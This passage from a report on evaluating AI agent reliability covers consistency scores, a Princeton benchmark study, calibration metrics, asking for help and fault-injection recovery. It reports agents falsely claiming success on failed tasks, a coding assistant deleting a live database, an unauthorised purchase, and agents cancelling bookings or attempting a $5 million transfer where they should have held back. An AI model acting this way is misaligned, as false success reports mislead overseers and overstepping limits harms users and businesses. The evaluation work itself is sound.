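The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest, at 1/4, when half the runs succeed. Subtracting the ratio of the variance to that maximum from 1 gives 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which equals (2*p̂* − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, four successes and one failure score 0.36, and three successes and two failures score 0.04.

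An earlier version of the study had a mistake in this formula. The researchers explain in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, that they had used a variance estimate meant for inferring a population's variance from a small sample. For pass-or-fail data, that estimate is too large by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software replaced with zero. Four readers pointed out the mistake. The early outcome consistency figures are too low, and all figures below come from the corrected version.

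The corrected score describes the runs that took place, and with few runs it makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is, because some tasks come out unanimous by luck. The average measured score for a task is:

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

Agent B would therefore score about 0.49 with five runs per task and 0.57 with three, although its true value is 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

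A few runs also give little information about an agent's reliability on any one task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task, at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

### Consistency of actions and costs

Two runs can reach the same result through quite different steps. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in three ways, the first two of which compare every pair of runs.

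- **Action mix** is how similar the proportions of each type of action are. The measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.
- **Action order** is how similar the sequences are. The measure is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.
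- **Resource use** is how steady the time, cost and number of calls are. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average these ratios and take *e* to the power of minus the average, so a typical variation of 50% gives a score of 0.61.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays the refund and replies to the customer. In a second run, it checks the policy before looking up the order. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the score for action mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions, so the score for action order is 0.5.

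The action mix compares only types of action, so it counts a $40 payment and a $4,000 payment as the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured variation in both the tools agents used and the details they supplied to each tool. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order, with an average score of 0.87, but less consistent in the details, at 0.69. Agents with very similar tool sequences got 90.2% of tasks right, against 61.2% for those with less similar ones. Differences in the details were not significantly related to success. That may reflect the tasks tested, since many details, such as the wording of a search, can vary harmlessly, unlike the amount of a refund.

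### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and that each have one short correct answer. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used 26 of its 50 tasks, leaving out the 24 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

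When the tasks with label errors were removed, accuracy rose. The agents' confidence also matched their results much better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But consistency didn't reliably improve. This is unsurprising given the formula, because (2*p̂* − 1)² stays at 1 if a wrong key turns five successes into five failures.

On GAIA, some agents could read the correct answers in a file or find copies of the benchmark online, and file paths revealed the name of the test. The researchers fixed these problems before producing the current figures.

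The researchers ran each task five times, then tested the agents under altered conditions. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each task in five ways that kept the meaning but added typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. They changed the format of the tools, for instance by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also made tool calls fail at random, and asked each agent after each task how confident it was. GPT-4o then read the records of the agents' work and judged whether they had broken rules, such as those requiring them to check a customer's identity or refund the right amount.

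The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability (how well stated confidence matches results) and robustness (how much of its accuracy an agent keeps under altered conditions). The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resource use.

The table gives the range across all 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks, and the separate results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark*. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

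| Measure | Range, 15 agents | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17–0.80 | 0.603 | 0.795 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Action mix | 0.77–0.90 | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Action order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.754 | 0.815 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Resource use | 0.68–0.81 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
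| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.76–0.96 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Altered tool formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.894 | 0.919 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Injected faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| No rule broken | 0.67–0.99 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

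On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern across the 15 models, with overall reliability improving moderately in newer models on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while agents can fail in many more ways on the open web.

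The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Costs varied especially widely between runs on GAIA, and most models' costs became harder to predict on its harder questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though not noticeably more consistent on τ-bench.

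Reliability couldn't have risen as far as accuracy did, because it started much closer to the top of its scale. The least accurate agent, at 17%, has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the highest reliability of any agent is 0.87. The flat results for outcome consistency on GAIA are therefore better evidence than the headline comparison that accuracy and consistency improve separately.

The τ-bench results also rest on few runs. The researchers describe five runs per task, but the success rates for both OpenAI models match three runs on each of the 26 tasks, since 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs and 60.3% is 47 in 78. With three runs, a task with mixed results has an outcome consistency of 1/9, so the overall scores of 0.829 for GPT-5.5 and 0.795 for GPT-5.2 mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six.

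The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of pass^k. GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs and 23 or 24 in at least one, so its pass^3 is about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%, compared with an accuracy of 79.5%.

### Confidence, altered conditions and broken rules

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination, how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the averages for the 15 agents range from only 0.54 to 0.75. An agent's average confidence may therefore roughly match its success rate even when its confidence on individual tasks is a poor guide to which ones it failed.

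Rewritten prompts lowered some agents' accuracy more than broken tools did. On GAIA, the least robust agent kept 66% of its accuracy when the questions contained typos and abbreviations, while another kept all of it. Rabanser and colleagues think misreading a request does less damage on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are possible, than on the web, where it can lead the agent to run a different search.

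The high scores for injected faults are less impressive than they look. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, but the test software itself retried failed calls up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls still failed after the retries. The researchers note that their faults and format changes cover a small part of what agents meet in real use.

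Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, except for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in four, but a difference of one run is too small to be meaningful. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, the same kind of fault as the refund agent's.

The safety score is 1 minus risk. Risk is the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, the same measure that Pan and colleagues use. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate, although GPT-5.5's five violations average 0.6, slightly worse than medium. Its safety score is still 0.96 because violations were infrequent.

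The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average. They treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average, and an agent that makes a minor mistake in 4% of tasks could also score 0.99. Errors by the language model that acts as judge matter too. The researchers list their reliance on it as a limitation and hope to add human checks.

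### Agents that are consistently wrong

One objection to outcome consistency is that an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. In the Princeton data, the least accurate agent on GAIA answers 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency is 0.84, level with the three highest-ranked agents, which answer between 68% and 79% correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be used alongside accuracy, and they see value in consistent failure. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause, and its users can avoid giving it those tasks. These benefits depend on somebody knowing which tasks the agent fails. In deployment, people often have to decide whether to trust a result without knowing the right answer. They may run the agent again to see whether the results match, but an agent that fails consistently could give the same wrong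 answer each time.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether agents are right more often when they act consistently, using 8,000 runs on 200 tasks. Consistency was measured by counting the different action sequences an agent produced for the same task. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro was right 16.5 percentage points more often when it acted consistently than when it didn't. The gap was 11.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5. There was no gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got over 90% of the easy tasks right either way.

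On hard tasks, the relation between consistency and correctness reversed. Models acted consistently in 61 cases on hard tasks and were wrong in 52 of them. Hard tasks were defined as those the models got right less than 40% of the time, so most answers were likely to be wrong anyway, but consistent behaviour did not make a right answer more likely. Difficulty could also explain part of Yagubyan's result, because easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers.

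Disagreement between runs is therefore a reason for a supervisor to check the agent's work, but agreement is a poor reason to skip the check. pass^k avoids the original objection because an agent that always fails scores zero. But it doesn't distinguish tasks the agent always fails from tasks it fails occasionally, which need different remedies.

### Varied routes and improving models

Another objection is that variety can be useful. A programming agent adding a check to a login form can start with the page, the server or the tests and produce sound code in each case. An agent that tries several routes may also cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and recommend leaving action consistency out of the score where variety is useful, and setting the weights to suit the job.

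A test of a refund agent might allow it to read the policy before or after the order, but require it to confirm the customer's identity before paying. Checking that rule directly would catch a violation that a similarity score could miss, because two runs that both skip the identity check can be perfectly similar.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make the measure redundant only at perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is always consistent. They add that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that until they get there, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

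An agent with average success *P* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*P* − 1)², so the range of possible scores narrows as accuracy rises above 50%. At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95% the minimum is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. Most agents in the Princeton study have accuracies at which outcome consistency adds information. On GAIA, two agents with accuracies of 31% and 33% have outcome consistencies of 0.73 and 0.58. Across all 15 agents, the dashboard's figures give a correlation of about 0.43 between accuracy and outcome consistency, so neither predicts the other well.

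The newest models in the study came out in spring 2026, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the current results. If later models solve nearly all of these tasks, their outcome consistency will necessarily approach 1, and testers will need harder tasks to distinguish agents by this measure.

### Consistency scores and harm

Rabanser and colleagues do not test whether their scores predict harm in deployment. They look back at three known failures: a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. For each, they name measures that could have revealed the risk beforehand. The chatbot, for example, might have given different answers to people who asked the same question.

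That is plausible, but the researchers did not test those systems before the failures occurred. Three failures also can't show how many agents with equally poor scores did no harm. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores before deploying an agent, but they have no deployment data to base them on. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

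An agent can also score well on these tests while making rare but expensive errors. If the refund agent overpays on every bulk order and never otherwise, its outcome consistency is 1. If it instead overpays at random on 0.5% of all requests, its outcome consistency is 0.98 and its pass^5 is 97.5%. Either agent could lose the retailer $19,800 per thousand requests.

Repeating the test would not help much unless the test included requests that the agent handles wrongly. If bulk orders make up 0.5% of all requests, a random sample of 26 has about an 88% chance of containing none. In that case, the agent that always overpays on bulk orders would get a perfect score whether each request was run five times or fifty.

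## Tests of whether an agent's confidence matches its success

A supervisor who can't check every refund needs to know which ones to check. If the refund agent were less confident about bulk orders than about single items, she could catch the five expensive mistakes by reviewing only the bulk orders. This requires the agent to be less confident on the tasks it gets wrong. Testers can check this by recording its confidence on many tasks and comparing it with the results.

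### How testers obtain an agent's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. It can answer in words, such as "fairly sure", or in numbers, which are easier to score. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent attach a number from 0 to 100 to every action, estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) allows for several uncertainty scores at each step.

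Another method estimates an agent's confidence from the probabilities that its language model assigns to tokens. If most of the chosen tokens had a low probability, the model could easily have written something else. Testers need access to these probabilities, which not every model provides. The probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so a model can assign a high probability to every token in a sentence that proposes the wrong refund.

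Testers can also infer confidence from agreement between runs. If an agent refunds $40 in eight runs out of ten, they treat it as 80% confident that $40 is the right refund. This method takes ten runs instead of one, and agents often make the same mistake in many runs of a hard task.

Before a task, an agent's estimate of its chance of success can help someone decide whether to give it the task. During the task, an estimate can help them decide whether to stop the agent, and afterwards, whether to accept the result.

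Early research mostly concerned questions with a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces its approach to that work. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests recent models on multiple-choice questions. Two scored better than the human tester, though newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. These results may not carry over to agents, whose success depends on a long series of searches, edits and tool calls.

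### Calibration and discrimination

Let *c* be the confidence an agent states on a task, and let *y* be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Four measures are common.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) compares confidence with success in groups. The tester sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin:

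ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

**The Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. If a task succeeds with probability *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its chance of success.

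**The area under the ROC curve** (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of successes above a confidence threshold against the share of failures above it, for every threshold.

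The **risk-coverage curve** shows how often an agent fails when people accept only its most confident work. Coverage is the share of tasks they accept, and risk is the failure rate among those tasks.

Three hypothetical agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence. The second and third both succeed on 95% of the easier half of the tasks and 45% of the harder half. The second states those figures as its confidence, while the third states 99% for the easier half and 90% for the harder half.

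| Stated confidence | Always 70% | 95% or 45% | 99% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failure rate at 50% coverage | 30% | 5% | 5% |

The agent that always states 70% has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Its calibration is perfect, but a supervisor who wants to review its riskiest tasks has to pick at random. The agent that states 99% or 90% has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, yet it is far more useful to her. Once she learns that the tasks rated 90% are riskier, she can review that half, and the other half will have a failure rate of only 5%.

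A tester with enough past results can recalibrate an overconfident agent, for example by relabelling 99% as 95% and 90% as 45%. Recalibration normally keeps the tasks in the same order of confidence, so it can remove calibration error but can't improve discrimination.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an error costs $200 and a review costs $10. If the agent acts alone on a task that succeeds with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × $200. This is less than $10 only when *p* is above 95%. In general, with a loss *L* and a review cost *r*, the agent should act alone when:

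*p* > 1 − *r*/*L*

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate near the threshold. If tasks marked 96% succeed 96% of the time, leaving them unreviewed costs an average of $8 each, less than the $10 cost of a review. If they succeed only 85% of the time, the average cost rises to $30. Over 1,000 such tasks, the retailer would save $10,000 on reviews but lose $30,000 to failures.

The formula assumes that a review catches every error. A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors saves an average of $60 per faulty task, which lowers the threshold to about 83%, because a poor review is worth paying for only when the risk is high. A larger loss raises the threshold. If a mistaken bulk refund costs $3,960 and a perfect review costs $10, the agent should issue the refund without review only if its confidence is above 99.75%.

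*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a similar rule for a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one. The small model continually estimates its chance of success and hands over the task when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. A mathematical bound relates the rule's performance to how well calibrated that estimate is. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the paper leaves open whether token probabilities in real models are calibrated well enough.

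### Overconfidence in programming agents

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it, and afterwards, when it read the finished change. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

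| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the task | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence afterwards | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
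| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier scores, best to worst | 0.31–0.40 | 0.51–0.77 | 0.26–0.36 |
| Brier score from always stating the true average | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of tasks solved. Every Brier score is worse than it would have been if the model's confidence on each task had equaled its overall success rate. Across all models and methods, confidence was 70% or higher in 62% of the estimates for failed tasks, but below 30% in only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks.

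Faulty tests that reject correct code could explain some of these 34- to 39-point gaps. In the Princeton study, removing mislabelled tasks from τ-bench improved the agents' calibration. But to fully explain the gaps, the tests would have to reject correct work on about a third of all tasks.

The estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary ones made afterwards, although they were based on less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The differences are not statistically reliable, since the 95% interval for GPT's score of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

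Looking for bugs helped in some cases. One task was to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The change failed. But for GPT, looking for bugs lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad work (11 and 12 points). That improves calibration when most estimates are too high, but it doesn't make failures easier to find. Looking for bugs reduced GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01, and always stating 35% would have done just as well.

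Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that their predictions were correct. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set. Every model was overconfident. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first step. The Sonnet models improved at this early on, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks that would succeed, and then got worse as their confidence also grew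 on tasks that would fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimator's confidence instead fell during the work in 97% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT. Three quarters of the way through, the average estimate of Claude's chance of success was 17%, below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as steeply in successful runs as in failed ones, so a supervisor who stopped the agent when confidence fell would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failed one. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while the estimator in the other study judged another agent's progress. That could explain much of the difference in results.

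Agents are also overconfident in tasks other than coding. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot, and the simulator recorded whether each task was complete. The paper reports that every model that sometimes failed also claimed success in some of those failures, and that DeepSeek V3.1 claimed success in every trial.

### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Each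 model saw the results of its earlier contracts, and the researchers ran 512 series.

GPT-4.1 remained confident despite its failures and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time. It did not get better at telling which contracts it would complete successfully, and its profits rose mainly because it took fewer risks. Several other models improved for the same reason.

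The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated, but they lost money because those stated chances were too high. This is some evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects how it will act. However, the researchers switched off lengthy reasoning for this experiment, and the only penalty for a program that failed a test was the loss of an imaginary dollar.

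### Confidence over a sequence of actions

An agent can reasonably have high confidence in each step but low confidence in the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds only about 67% of the time. An agent that reports its confidence in the latest step would still state 98% throughout.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways of turning step estimates into one figure for the task: using the last estimate, the average or the lowest. In one test of an ordinary agent that alternates reasoning with actions, the calibration error was 0.306 for the last estimate, 0.286 for the average and 0.255 for the lowest. The lowest estimate did best because one bad step can make the whole task fail, but in the 20-step example even the lowest estimate would be 98%.

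Tools can make agents more overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found severe overconfidence in agents that search for evidence and attributed it to unreliable material in the search results. A document that looks relevant can raise an agent's confidence in a wrong answer.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate confidence from the record of the whole run. They calculate 48 features from the token probabilities, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A simple statistical model then learns from past successes and failures how much weight to give each feature.

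On graduate-level science questions, this reduced ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so much of the drop in ECE could come from lowering confidence on almost everything. Most of the study's eight test sets consist of questions with a definite answer. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

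Hathidara trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model to better estimate its chance of success as it worked. During training, the model attempted each task in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, six times. It received a higher reward, based on the Brier score, when its confidence at each step was closer to the attempt's final result. Four versions of this training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115.

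Most of the improvement in calibration error (ECE) came from the model becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence fell from about 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts usually run longer and so contribute more steps. As Hathidara points out, stating the average success rate of 5.7% at every step would give an ECE near zero. It would also give a Brier score of about 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained models.

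Discrimination improved less, with AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This figure combines the ability to recognise which tasks will be hard with the ability to recognise which of several attempts at the same task is going badly, and Hathidara separated the two. In ALFWorld, most of the improvement was in recognising hard tasks, and there was no reliable improvement in telling attempts apart. In another game, TextWorld, the model did get better at telling attempts apart early on. A supervisor could use the ability to recognise hard tasks to decide which ones to give the agent, but would need the ability to tell attempts apart to decide when to stop it.

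The length of an attempt can also make an agent's confidence look more informative than it is. Late steps are more likely to come from failing attempts, so any confidence that declines over time will appear to predict failure. In ALFWorld, ranking early steps above late ones, without using the agent's confidence, gave a higher AUROC over all steps than the confidence did. Comparing steps at the same point in the task removes this effect.

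### When agents ask for help

An agent that knows it may fail can ask a person for help, but it has to turn its doubt into a question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person, who supplies the missing detail if the question addresses it. The agent usually has to start the work before it can see what is missing.

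The researchers score questions by precision, the share that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine them as:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three runs when it was given all the information. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. It found 61.2% of the gaps in the information, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and it found 14.0% of the gaps. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information.

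The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of the cases classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Asking for a confidence score might help with Claude's failures, but probably not with those of an agent that doesn't notice a problem.

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, however serious a mistake is. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four out of five gaps scores only 14.5%. If each question cost $10 and each unresolved gap cost $200, the questions would cost $500 and prevent $800 of losses. For a supervisor with those costs, the low score would understate the value of asking, though she might still find 50 questions too many.

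*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification, for example because two records conflict or a safety check has failed. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should not.

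Some models raised problems too late. When a customer asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. For problems that emerged during a task, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had already received the warning sign from a tool.

### What a calibration score can predict

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on how the tester groups the tasks. Suppose an agent states 60% confidence on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half, but succeeds on 80% of the first half and 60% of the second. It is more confident on the tasks where it succeeds less often. If the tester uses one bin for all stated confidence from 50% to 100%, average confidence and average success are both 70%, so ECE is zero. With ten bins, ECE is 0.2.

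An evaluator who uses more bins needs more tasks. With 100 tasks spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an expected calibration error of about 0.10 by chance. Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence much larger than that, but a difference of a few hundredths between two agents tested on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance.

A good calibration score may also stop applying when the tasks change. The agents described earlier succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 50% to 80% of the work after release, overall success falls from 70% to 55%. The agent that always states 70% is then overconfident by 15 points, while the agent that states 95% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones remains calibrated as long as its success on each kind stays the same. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each important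 kind of task. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of their method trained on other test sets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA. This is encouraging, but a new test set is a smaller change than new customers, whose requests may be unlike any in the tests.

An agent's confidence that it will succeed also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would cause. An agent may be 95% sure of a $2 refund and 95% sure of a $4,000 refund, but the second needs review much more. Agents don't seem to become more cautious on their own when an action could do more harm. Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In one test where they should have refused, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account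 didn't hold enough money. A retailer therefore needs to base its review thresholds on the possible loss.

Rare errors made with high confidence are the hardest to catch. If the refund agent states 100% confidence on all 1,000 requests and gets five wrong, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.005, which is near-perfect. Good discrimination doesn't rule out such errors either. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 requests. It gives 45 errors of $2 each a lower confidence than any correct refund, but gives the other five, all bulk refunds, the same high confidence as the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.95. A supervisor who reviews everything marked with low confidence catches the 45 small errors and saves $90, but misses the five bulk refunds, which lose the retailer $19,800.

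The most useful test therefore measures the failure rate among tasks that nobody will review. Supporting a 99.75% threshold for bulk refunds requires about 1,200 consecutive successes above it, by the rule of three, and all of them must be bulk refunds. The experiments give some reason for concern about confidence this high. When Gemini 3 Pro stated close to 100% confidence in the SWE-bench Pro tests, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. Even after Hathidara's training, the agent remained overconfident on the steps where it was most confident.

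These experiments measure test results, correct answers, completed games and actions in simulated accounts, not whether better calibration reduces harm in deployment. The contracts come closest because they penalize failure, but the gains there came mostly from general caution. A company could test the link directly by splitting requests into two groups and reviewing the same number in each, chosen by the agent's confidence in one group and at random in the other, then auditing the losses in both. The result would also depend on how supervisors respond to the confidence they see.

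## Fault-injection tests of recovery

Some mistakes will get past a supervisor however well she chooses which refunds to review, and the loss then depends on what the agent does next. Testers study this by fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose, such as making the payment service time out halfway through a refund. This way, they don't have to wait for real failures, and they know exactly when each fault began.

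### The steps of recovery

Suppose the refund agent pays $4,000 instead of $40 at 10:00, and makes the same mistake on two more orders before it notices at 10:30. It stops paying bulk refunds, works out that it misread the quantity on the orders, cancels the two payments that the bank hasn't yet sent, and tells the supervisor about all three. By 11:00 it is handling bulk orders correctly again. It overpaid by $11,880 and got back $7,920.

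An agent can do well at one of these steps and badly at the next, so each needs its own measure.

| Step | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detection delay: time or number of steps from the error to its recognition | 30 minutes |
| Stop further damage | Harm done after the first error | Two more overpayments, $7,920 |
| Diagnose | Share of failures whose cause the agent identifies correctly | One of one |
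| Undo or compensate | Share of harmful actions undone | Two of three |
| Resume | Recovery rate (share of failures after which correct work resumes) and mean time to repair (average time from detection to correct work) | Resumed after 30 minutes |
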